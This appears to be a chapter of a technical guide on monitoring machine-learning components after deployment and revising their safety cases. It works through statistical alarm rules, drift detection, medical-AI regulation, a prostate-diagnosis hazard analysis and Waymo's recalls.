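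An indicator can have more than one threshold. Participants in a workshop held by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) suggested a lower threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025) records that participants also wanted thresholds set low enough to leave time to prevent harm.

### When nobody knows the true answer

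Counting a pedestrian detector's dangerous misses requires knowing when a pedestrian was there. If the detector misses a person and the driver brakes, the car may record nothing unusual. In medicine, the correct diagnosis may become known years later or not at all. One product in the MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator works through difficult cases with developers, helps to identify inherited eye diseases. Genetic tests could confirm its results, but they can take a long time and are often inconclusive.

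Engineers therefore combine several incomplete sources.

| Source | What it can show | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of a random sample | The error rate across all cases | It seldom includes rare errors, and reviewers may make the same mistakes as the model |
| Disagreement between channels, such as radar and camera | Cases in which at least one channel is wrong | It excludes errors that both channels make |
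| Human corrections | Errors that users notice | Corrections fall when users check less, even if the model gets worse |
| Near misses, such as sudden braking by the driver | Dangerous situations that caused no injury | It excludes cases in which nobody reacted, and cautious drivers produce more records |
| Incident reports | Serious harm, including kinds nobody predicted | Many incidents go unreported, and the number of encounters is often unknown |

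Suppose 40,000 encounters contain four dangerous misses. A random audit of 1,000 encounters has about a 10% chance of including any of them. Reviewing every encounter in which the radar and camera disagree is more efficient. If there are 400 of these, a small team can examine them all.

The channels agree in the remaining 39,600 encounters. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of these and find no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.3%. That allows for almost 120 undiscovered misses, while the requirement permits four. The disagreements are the best place to look for errors, but reviewing them cannot establish that the total is low enough.

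How often people agree with a model is also hard to interpret. The MHRA workshop examined FAMOS, a dashboard on trial in two hospitals. It tracks the model's outputs, the quality of its inputs and how often clinicians agree with the model. Agreement could rise because the model has improved or because clinicians have stopped questioning it, so the dashboard's developers use agreement as a sign of automation bias and not as a measure of accuracy.

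A lack of incident reports is hard to interpret. By the March 2025 workshop, the MHRA had received few reports about medical AI. Participants thought the products might be performing well, but also that effective monitoring might be difficult, or that people might not know what to report or how. Some manufacturers may fear that a report would look like an admission of fault.

### How many misses are too many

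Suppose the team can count every dangerous miss. If misses occur independently at the permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, the number in 40,000 encounters follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4:

P(*x* misses) = e⁻⁴ × 4ˣ / *x*!

Five or six misses in a period would not be unusual. Nine or more would occur by chance in about 2.1% of periods, so a team might investigate when the count reaches nine.

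This rule can miss a serious deterioration. If the true rate doubles, the expected count is eight, and the count reaches the threshold of nine only 41% of the time. Even if the rate triples, there is a 15% chance of seeing eight or fewer. A count below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the requirement still holds.

Incomplete reporting makes the problem worse. If only half of the misses are reported, a car with twice the permitted rate will have about four recorded misses and appear to be on target. The team has to estimate the share of misses it detects, for example with a random audit, and adjust the expected number accordingly.

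The calculation also assumes that misses occur independently. If one software fault causes six misses in a single foggy week, the Poisson formula gives that count a probability near zero because it treats the misses as unrelated. Engineers should investigate such a cluster even if the total stays below the threshold.

### Why monthly checks cause false alarms

A 2.1% chance of a false alarm applies to one check. If a large fleet has 40,000 encounters every month, and the team checks each month separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

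1 − (1 − 0.021)¹² ≈ 23%

Over five years it is about 73%. Checking the running total each month has a similar effect, because each check is another opportunity for the total to cross the threshold by chance. Raising the threshold to 12 misses would cut the yearly figure to about 1%, but the team would then need nine months on average to notice that the rate had doubled.

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) test does better by adding up small excesses over time. If *x*ₜ is the number of misses in month *t*, the test calculates

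*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches a limit *h*. With *k* = 6, a month with four misses lowers the sum, and a month with eight raises it by 2. The sum never falls below zero, so a long good period does not hide a later decline. Monthly counts of 8, 7, 8, 8 and 8 give sums of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. With *h* = 8, the alarm comes in the fifth month, although no single month reached nine misses.

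| Rule | Average time to a false alarm at the permitted rate | Average time to an alarm after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more misses in one month | 47 months | 2.5 months |
| 12 or more misses in one month | About 1,100 months | 9 months |
| CUSUM with *k* = 6 and *h* = 8 | About 1,700 months | 4.6 months |

The CUSUM test detects the doubled rate in about half the time that the 12-miss rule needs, and it raises fewer false alarms. The 9-miss rule is even faster, so a team that needs few resources to investigate an alarm might prefer it and accept an unnecessary investigation every four years.

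### Betting against the safety claim

A *test martingale* limits the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, whereas CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea as a game in which a bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1 and the probability that the wealth ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*, however often anyone checks. If the alarm is set to go off at 50 units, the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life is therefore at most 2%.

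For the monthly count, a simple fair bet multiplies the wealth by 2ˣ × e⁻⁴, where *x* is the number of misses. A month with eight misses multiplies it by 4.7, and a month with four multiplies it by 0.29. Three months with eight misses each at the start of service would bring the wealth to about 103 and raise the alarm. But after a year with four misses a month, the wealth is almost zero, and it would take 13 months with eight misses each to reach 50.

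Better betting strategies lose less in quiet periods. Another remedy is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which starts a new bet at every step and adds up the results. As with CUSUM, the team then gives up the lifetime guarantee and instead controls the average time to a false alarm.

Prinster and colleagues detected harmful changes by betting on conformal p-values calculated from the model's prediction errors. They measured how many observations passed between a harmful change and the alarm, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%. The comparison method directly tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's predicted range.

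| Data | WATCH | Direct tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was three to five times faster. With the weaker guarantee on average time, it was barely faster on two of the three data sets. An ordinary conformal martingale was as fast as WATCH, whose main advantage is that it can adapt to harmless changes. When the researchers made such a change to the population in the medical data, the model's predicted ranges remained as reliable as guaranteed. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH reweighted its calibration data and did not.

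The theory had to be corrected after publication because earlier versions omitted an assumption about how new data may depend on past data. Prinster and colleagues showed with a counterexample that some such assumption is necessary. They state that the correction does not affect their experiments.

WATCH needs the true answer for every observation, which is its main limitation for a safety case. If pathology results arrive six months late, an alarm after 116 observations will also come six months late. WATCH also tests for a change in the data, so an alarm does not show that the component has breached its requirement.

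### Detecting harmful drift with few labels

Engineers call a change in the inputs *data drift* and a change in the relation between inputs and true answers *concept drift*. Data drift occurs when a hospital starts to treat older patients. If a new strain of bacteria makes an infection more dangerous for children, children with the same patient records are now at higher risk, which is concept drift. Methods that examine only the inputs cannot detect concept drift if the records look the same as before.

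With a small random sample of true answers, a team can use another model for the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate in its basic form as

error rate = (errors according to the second model, on unlabelled cases) + (true errors − errors according to the second model, on labelled cases)

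where each term is a rate. Suppose a second model reviews 10,000 images and concludes that the detector was wrong on 3% of them. On 200 other images, people find errors in 5%, while the second model finds them in 4%. The correction is 1 percentage point, so the estimate is 4%.

This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, because the labelled cases correct its bias. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, which allows an earlier alarm. The system raises the alarm when a lower bound on the error rate in service exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. Zhang and colleagues report faster and more accurate monitoring than with methods that use only labelled or only unlabelled data, in tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications.

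The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases are a random sample of current use, so a hospital cannot substitute the cases that clinicians chose to correct. The method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If the rate is 3% for a year and then rises to 5%, the average takes another year to reach 4%. To detect such a rise sooner, a team with a tolerance of 1 percentage point would have to restart the average regularly and allot each restart a share of the permitted false alarms.

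Other methods need no labels in service. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues, who train an estimator of the model's errors and monitor the estimator's output. Zhang and colleagues object that the false-alarm guarantees of such methods depend on calibration assumptions that are hard to check, and that the methods usually need many samples. Concept drift poses a further problem for safety because it can make the error estimator wrong at the same time as the model.

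*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends the betting approach to text and other unstructured data. The monitor continually updates its estimate of what kind of change is under way. On three data sets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, it detected changes faster than monitors that use a fixed measure at the same false-alarm level. A calibration set of 30 examples could be enough to control false alarms. The method detects changes in the text, but clinicians still have to judge whether those changes are harmful.

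Many teams use drift in inputs and outputs as a substitute for performance because true answers are often unavailable. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) describe this practice in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 100 academic publications and 36 blogs, white papers and similar sources. They also found that there are few automated tools users can adapt to their own systems, and that methods for monitoring responsible use are much less mature than those for monitoring technical performance. Drift is a reasonable trigger for an audit, but performance can also fall without it, so drift alone cannot support G6.7.

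### Monitoring in radiology

Hospitals have an advantage over carmakers in monitoring, because a radiologist usually examines the same image as the model and writes a report. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to monitor how people use an AI tool, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and how accurate it is.

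Monitoring only a tool's accuracy would miss the failure in one of the College's hypothetical cases. A triage tool moves urgent brain scans to the top of the reporting list, but it is not approved for children. A radiographer notices a bleed on a child's scan and says nothing, assuming the tool will flag it, and the report comes hours late. An audit of the scans the tool assessed would find no error, because the child's scan was not among them.

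The College's example audit concerns pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The hospital first runs the tool in shadow mode, where clinicians do not see its results, and compares its findings with the radiologists' reports. Experts then review the disagreements. The hospital repeats the audit once clinicians use the tool. A department with few resources can limit its review to the images the tool flagged, but this measures only how many alarms are correct and does not identify cases the tool missed.

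Even the fuller audit overestimates the tool's sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax. The radiologist and the tool both find 80, the radiologist alone finds 10, the tool alone finds 5, and both miss 5. Reviewing the disagreements confirms 95 cases, of which the tool found 85, or 89%. Its true sensitivity is 85%. To find cases that both missed, reviewers would have to re-examine a sample of images that both had considered normal.

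The College suggests that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits could trigger a review, and leaves sample sizes to each department. The sample size strongly affects how likely such a rise is to occur by chance. In audits of 100 cases, the rise would be from 3 disagreements to 8, which could easily be chance. In audits of 500, it would be from 15 to 40, which would rarely happen by chance.

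Some changes are large enough to detect without a sophisticated test. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a case in which a hospital upgraded its mammography system's software, and a breast-screening tool began to flag nearly half of all examinations, three times as many as before. The tool had not changed, but its threshold did not suit the new images. The team restored the usual rate by setting a new threshold. A department can check the share of flagged examinations daily because calculating it does not require confirmed diagnoses.

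In the other case, an update changed a tool that measures lung nodules. The department ran both versions on the same scans and found different nodule counts in 80% of cases. For about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up care. The comparison revealed the problem far sooner than patient outcomes could have, although it did not establish which version was right. Hospitals should therefore compare versions immediately when an update is planned, rather than wait for the next routine audit.

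### Findings from the AI Airlock

Participants in the MHRA's March 2025 workshop said manufacturers' monitoring was mostly limited and reactive. The programme's second phase gives some reasons why better monitoring is difficult.

Monitoring may detect statistically significant changes that do not matter to patients and miss changes that do. Octopath, a tool that looks for cancer in tissue samples, had a sensitivity of about 91%, with notable variation from week to week. The MHRA's report attributes this variation to changes in the patient population, but chance can also produce such variation. With 50 cancers a week, a tool with a constant sensitivity of 91% would often score anywhere from 83% to 99%. Weekly figures are therefore of little use without the number of cases used to calculate them.

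Averages can also hide poor performance in a small group. A tool that detects 80% of cancers in a group making up 5% of patients, and 96% in everyone else, could still detect about 95% overall. This concern arose with DeepX AI, a skin-cancer tool for which UK data on darker skin is scarce. Small groups produce few cases, so it takes longer to draw a conclusion from a separate indicator for each group. FAMOS did not include patients' demographic data, and participants warned that it could miss changes affecting particular groups.

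The Airlock also included TORTUS, a tool that writes notes from consultations, which had a guardrail to keep its output within its approved purpose. The guardrail worked in controlled tests, but according to one passage in the MHRA report it had no significant effect in real use, where clinicians were not trying to manipulate the tool. Elsewhere, the report states that out-of-scope content fell from about 39% of real-world notes to 20% with guardrails active. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the case is better evidence that safeguards need to be measured in real use than that this guardrail does or does not work.

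The evidence from Safe Summarisation, a product that condenses patient records, is more preliminary. It checks its summaries with automatic measures, including a second language model as judge. The MHRA concluded that such a judge is not sufficient alone, and participants noted that it may have the same blind spots as the model it assesses. The NHS explains in *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* that this work used synthetic data, so it does not show how well the monitoring would perform on real patients.

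According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants agreed in February 2026 that manufacturers should choose their monitoring signals before deployment. They also warned that a fixed set of test cases becomes less representative as a product reaches new patients and equipment. Replacing the cases solves that problem, but the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones, so a team should run the old and new sets together for a while. The third phase of the AI Airlock programme, which the MHRA announced on its *AI Airlock* page in October 2026, focuses on post-market surveillance.

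### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. After a postponement in 2026, the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses it lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. Cars largely fall under separate vehicle-approval rules. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices.

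In Great Britain, amending regulations passed in 2024 strengthened manufacturers' duties to monitor medical devices. The Royal College of Radiologists gives their starting date as 1 October 2024, while iatroX's *AI Airlock, MHRA & clinicians* gives 16 June 2025. The later date fits the MHRA's statement that the rules took effect after its pilot programme, which closed in March 2025. Separate radiation rules did start on 1 October 2024, and they require hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays and similar images, including the current version and its installation date. Hospitals need those dates to tell whether a change in performance followed an update.

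The British rules also count erroneous results from diagnostic devices as reportable incidents. A tool that is allowed to miss 5% of cases can therefore meet its ML safety requirement and still produce errors that its manufacturer must report. Some workshop participants feared that these reports would overwhelm the reporting system. The MHRA report states that the volume does not excuse manufacturers from reporting, and that those with many reports can arrange a tailored process with the regulator.

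## Returning to earlier stages when an assumption fails

Monitoring can show that a detector misses too many pedestrians, but its developers still have to decide how much of their earlier work to repeat. Both versions of AMLAS describe the method as iterative, and neither has a fixed rule for where to restart. In the 2021 version, Hawkins and colleagues link all six stages to a "Feedback and Iterate" thread and note that developers may have to return to the learning, data or even requirements stage after a failed verification test. In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues give one example in which developers study the conditions under which the model failed, decide whether to change its robustness requirements, and then collect more data.

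A team that restarts at too late a stage leaves the fault in place. For example, retraining the model will not help if the requirement permits the errors that injure people. Restarting at too early a stage can waste months while the faulty system stays in use.

### A rule for choosing the stage

The rule below is a reconstruction based on what each stage produces. Neither version of AMLAS contains it.

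| Finding | Stage to re-enter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis does not include this kind of harm | 1. Scoping | No requirement controls it |
| The component meets its limit, but the resulting harm is unacceptable | 2. Requirements | The limit is too weak, or an average hides a dangerous condition |
| Failures cluster in a condition with few examples in the data | 3. Data | The model had little to learn from |
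| Failures persist despite plenty of good examples | 4. Learning | The network or its training is unsuitable |
| The tests passed although the fault was already there | 5. Verification | The tests did not include the condition, or measured the wrong thing |
| The original model is right, but the installed one is wrong | 6. Deployment | The platform or the conversion changed the outputs |

If a failure matches several rows, developers should start at the earliest matching stage and work forward through every later stage whose inputs have changed.

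Better tests reveal a model's faults but do not repair them, so developers who return to verification will usually have to return to an earlier stage as well. A change of platform affects only the deployment stage if the model stays the same. If the new computer is too weak to run the model, developers need a different one and have to go back to the learning stage.

### Misses in low sun

Suppose engineers find 12 dangerous misses in a month with 40,000 encounters, when the requirement permits four. Nine of the misses occurred in the 400 encounters with a low sun ahead. The miss rate was 2.25% in those encounters, compared with less than 0.01% in other conditions.

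The easiest check is to run the recorded images through the original model. If it finds the pedestrians, the fault lies in the installed version, perhaps because developers calibrated its quantization scales on images from dull days. They can correct the conversion without retraining the model. If the original model misses the same people, the problem existed before the conversion.

The engineers next look at the images. If overexposure has turned a person and the background equally white, the image contains nothing for a model to learn from. The car would need a better camera or a second sensor, and because that changes the system, the team would have to return to scoping. In this example, most of the pedestrians are still faintly visible.

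Failure to brake is already in the hazard analysis, so there is no new hazard. But the requirement limits misses to 7% of all images, and only 1% of images are taken in low sun. The detector could miss everyone in low sun and add just one percentage point to its overall miss rate. The team therefore returns to stage two and sets a separate limit for low sun.

In stage three, the engineers find only 30 low-sun images among 20,000 training images, so they collect more from different roads and seasons. In stage four, they retrain the detector and check its results on the added images. If it still misses many people in them, more images of the same kind will probably not help, and the team should try a different network or a higher resolution. If it finds those people but misses others in low-sun images it was not trained on, the training data probably need more variety.

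The nine recorded misses can help with training or with verification, but not both, because a model that has learned from an image may recognise it without having learned to handle glare. Nine encounters are also too few for verification. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of people in low sun, the team would need about 300 separate encounters without a miss. The team then installs the new model, repeats the tests on the car's computer and adds integration scenarios with the sun ahead.

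If none of this works, the team may permanently exclude low sun from the operating environment. The description of that environment is an input to stage one, scoping, so the team has to return to that stage even though it has found no new hazard.

### A hazard analysis in a hospital

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a return to scoping. It analyses the Paige Prostate Suite as part of Articulate Pro, a study in three NHS hospital trusts. The software classifies each digital image of a biopsy slide as benign or suspicious. On a suspicious slide, it marks the spot most likely to contain cancer and displays a tissue map that fades the areas it classifies as benign. A second tool grades the tumour and estimates its length.

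The researchers began by mapping the clinical workflow. A laboratory prepares and scans the biopsy, the software analyses the slides, and the pathologist can press a button to see its results before making the final diagnosis. They then mapped the flow of data between computer systems. The hospital did not allow the software direct access to patients' identities, so the hospital removed them before analysis and matched the results to patients afterwards, which created a risk of attaching a result to the wrong patient. The hospital's IT specialists reduced this risk by creating a unique link for each patient's results. The three sites connected the software in different ways, so each needs its own analysis of these errors.

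A team of clinicians, machine-learning specialists and safety engineers looked for hazards by applying the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and incorrect to each flow of information. They identified eight hazards and rated them with the existing controls in place, but before any correction by a pathologist.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide with cancer classified as benign | Low | Significant | Moderate |
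| Benign slide classified as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Correct classification, but the marked spot is benign | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Correct classification, but the map shows too little of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Correct classification, but the map also includes benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Correct classification, but the map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
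| Correct classification, but the grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Late result | Low | Negligible | Minor |

An incomplete map, which the researchers call "under-annotated", matters partly because the software uses it to calculate tumour length. If a tumour occupies 6 millimetres of a 12-millimetre tissue sample but the map shows only 2, the software reports that the tumour occupies 17% of the sample instead of 50%. Clinicians give this measure less weight than the diagnosis and the grade, but it can help them decide whether a patient is suitable for surveillance.

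Paterson and colleagues present the incomplete map as a new hazard, but Jia and colleagues are less consistent. Jia and colleagues conclude that deployment revealed new hazards, but when they compare their list with the developer's, they class the incomplete map as a "more refined" definition of a general hazard, false quantification or grading. They give patient examples of four other hazards but none of an incomplete map, and they mention AMLAS only as related work. Their study is therefore better evidence that deployment can make a vague hazard precise than that AMLAS failed to reveal it.

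It is still worth returning to scoping for a precise definition. A tester cannot tell what to measure from "false quantification", but could check whether "the map shows too little of the tumour" by comparing the marked area with the area that a pathologist outlines.

The hazard also shows that a safety improvement can create new errors. The version approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no tissue map. In an earlier study without the map, a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the software marked a benign spot on the slide. The map reduces that risk by showing all suspicious areas, but three of the eight hazards are errors in the map.

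The top claim in the researchers' safety case is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deployment. They divide this claim by hazard and cause, but leave the wider evaluation and local safety teams to supply evidence for all five of the lowest-level claims. The risk ratings are judgements, because the team had no counts of how often each error occurs. The rating scale is also flawed, because a missed cancer has the highest severity, death or permanent harm, but its overall rating falls in a band described as "non-serious injury possible". The study offers a useful method for finding hazards, but it does not establish that the deployment was safe.

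### Results from Articulate Pro

A year later, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) reported the clinical results in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. The study covered 1,613 cases, of which pathologists assessed 1,049 with AI assistance. In one part of the study, they made a diagnosis before looking at the software's result. The second reading, with that result, changed the diagnosis or grade group for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%). For five patients (1.3%), the change could have affected treatment. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 3%.

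These figures show that the software influences diagnoses, but not whether it makes them more accurate or how often any of the eight hazards occurred.

In the trial, AI-assisted cases were also significantly less likely to need immunohistochemistry, a staining test that helps pathologists distinguish cancer from benign tissue. The odds ratios were 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33 at the three sites. If half of all cases had needed the test without AI, a ratio of 0.33 would reduce that share to a quarter. This result bears directly on the safety case because Jia and colleagues list the test as a control against both false negatives and false positives.

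Browning and colleagues present this as a reduction in unnecessary testing, and it may well be. But if pathologists skip the test because the software seems confident, they will also skip it in some cases where the software is wrong. The software would then weaken a control that the hazard analysis relied on to guard against the software's errors. The hospitals should check a sample of the cases where the test was skipped and, if they find missed errors, return to scoping.

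### Protecting people before the correction is ready

Finding the right stage and repeating the work can take months, so operators need protection in the meantime. They can narrow the operational design domain (ODD), add a monitor or withdraw the system, although none of these corrects the model.

In the low-sun example, the detector still finds the pedestrian in 391 of 400 encounters. Switching off automatic braking would remove its protection in those 391 encounters to avoid relying on it in the other nine. A better temporary measure is to leave it on, calculate when the sun will be low and ahead, and warn the driver not to rely on automatic braking at those times. A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so its operator should keep it off the affected roads at those times.

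Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has used such restrictions. Its software could let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in a recall report (2026) that it had restricted motorway driving until it could find and address the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and began resuming motorway driving on 25 June. Waymo acted faster after one of its empty cars encountered a flooded section of road on 20 April. It imposed new weather restrictions that day and started a recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

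A temporary restriction needs a condition for lifting it. That condition should be evidence that the correction works, not just that the software has been updated.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's cars also illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the fault appeared with a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had features to stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and as a result it could wrongly classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and make the car drive on.

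Waymo does not disclose in the report whether a learned model makes these predictions, so the case is evidence about updates to automated driving software, not about machine learning in particular.

Field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Waymo decided on an urgent correction on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. The company knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Texas officials had asked the company to suspend service in school districts, but it declined because it considered the correction sufficient.

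Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms extended.

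That incident happened differently from the failure described in the recall report, so the correction may have removed the original fault and still left other ways for a car to pass a stopped bus. By the rule above, the team should respond to the remote assistant's mistake by returning to scoping, the stage at which developers following the 2021 guidance consider the part people play in the system. The team should test the fault it has corrected and also the whole claim that a car remains stopped for a school bus, whatever the cause of a failure.

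In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March.

The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the later period is much longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update that corrected it, and about 50 more passed before the inquiry. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the correction, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 73%. Any such estimate also has to allow for school holidays and changes in the number of cars.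 Even with a lower rate, the correction would be inadequate if cars continued to pass children boarding a bus.

### How retraining breaks what used to work

The August release caused trouble in a situation that the earlier software had handled. Retraining a neural network can do the same, because training on new images adjusts weights that the network also uses for every other image. For example, adding low-sun images to the training data can change the network's output for a pedestrian on a dull day.

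In the invented results below, the new model misses fewer pedestrians overall.

| Condition | Test images | Misses by the old model | Misses by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | 500 | 150 | 40 |
| Dull daylight | 4,500 | 60 | 120 |
| Other daylight | 5,000 | 90 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 250 |

Low sun is far more common in the test set than on the road. If low sun accounts for 1% of images on the road, dull daylight for 45% and other daylight for 54%, the update makes the car less safe by raising the miss rate in use from 1.9% to 2.3%, even though it improves the test score.

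The new model can also make new errors even when the total stays the same, as with the 90 misses in other daylight. The same can happen after quantisation. Developers should therefore list every image that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They can also set a limit on how much worse the new model may be in any condition.

An update can also invalidate evidence about users. User training is a control for all eight hazards in the prostate study. Pathologists learn, for example, that the software may mark too much tissue when samples lie close together on a slide. A new version may make different errors, which users may miss if they are still watching for the old ones, so Jia and colleagues recommend informing clinicians of the changes.

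### Deciding which evidence survives

Repeating every test after every update would be safe but slow, so developers can use *change-impact analysis* to trace which claims and evidence depend on the part they have changed. The AMLAS argument diagrams already record many of these dependencies.

| Evidence | After retraining for low sun | After moving the same model to a new computer |
|---|---|---|
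| Hazard analysis | Keep, unless the function or its use changes | Keep, unless the new computer can fail in new ways |
| ML safety requirements | Add the limit for low sun | Keep |
| Data records | Add and check the new images | Keep |
| Verification results | Repeat in all conditions | Repeat on the new computer |
| Monitor thresholds | Set and test again | Test again |
| List of predicted errors | Rebuild from the new results | Check for differences |
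| Integration tests | Repeat | Repeat, especially for timing |

The analysis may miss effects of a change if the team has not recorded all the relevant links. For example, if nobody has recorded that a monitor uses the model's internal features, the team may replace the model but keep a monitor threshold that no longer suits it.

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at York proposed a more formal approach in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023). Their framework, *transfer assurance*, is for components that developers retrain after release, and it addresses the problem that a new model may invalidate the existing safety case. Claims about the road or the hospital may still hold, but claims about the old model's performance need new evidence. Paterson and colleagues still described the framework as ongoing work in 2025, so teams do not yet have a settled procedure.

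Denney, Pai and Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases* in 2015 to keep the argument up to date throughout a system's life. Developers connect claims to operational data and decide in advance how to respond when the data no longer support a claim. In the low-sun example, a rise in misses would cast doubt on the claim about daylight performance and every claim that depends on it.

Paterson and colleagues describe a later framework by Denney and Pai for aircraft that use a neural network to taxi without a crew. It includes safety indicators and a response for each kind of recovery the system may need. Paterson and colleagues cite the prostate study as the source for this framework, apparently by mistake.

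A dynamic safety case can quickly show that a known claim has lost its support. People still have to identify hazards that nobody has considered, and decide which stage to re-enter when a number on a dashboard rises.

### Changes approved in advance

Jia and colleagues note that an updated algorithm must go through a new regulatory review. This protects patients from untested changes, but it can leave a known fault in place for longer.

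In the United States, the FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The plan describes the permitted changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and how they could affect safety. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, when a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

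Such plans best suit changes that re-enter at stage three or later, because the hazards and requirements stay the same. A plan for the prostate software might allow retraining on slides from new scanners if sensitivity does not fall for any scanner already in use. Adding the tissue map would have been a poor candidate because it created new kinds of error that a test protocol written before the map existed would not have measured.

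The plan moves independent review earlier, when reviewers can examine the tests but not the results. The plan's pass marks therefore need to be specific, because a criterion such as "Performance shall not deteriorate" lets the manufacturer choose a favourable average.

### Speed and independent review

An independent review is worth waiting for if it is expected to prevent more harm than the delay allows. Suppose low sun causes nine dangerous misses a month, an update would prevent them all, and the review takes a month. Suppose also that the update has a 10% chance of containing a serious new fault, which would cause 100 misses before anyone withdrew the update. The expected harm is ten misses. If the review catches 80% of such faults, it prevents eight misses on average, but the delay allows nine, so immediate release is slightly better.

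If a temporary restriction prevents six of the nine monthly misses, only three a month still occur while the team reviews the correction, so the review is clearly worth the delay. Imposing the restriction immediately gives the team time to check the correction properly, whereas developers who release an urgent update without one have to get it right the first time.

The reviewers also need enough independence to question the diagnosis. Engineers who believe they have found the cause will naturally test whether they have removed it, while an independent reviewer is more likely to ask what else could cause the same harm.

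Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the damage if the update is bad, but provides only weak evidence that it is safe. If 5% of the fleet receives the update, those cars will have about 470 encounters in a week. Even if the update raised the rate of dangerous misses to 1 in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate, there would be a 63% chance of seeing no dangerous misses that week. Late detections would give an earlier warning. At the usual rate of 2%, engineers would expect about nine that week, so seeing 19 would be a good reason to stop the release.
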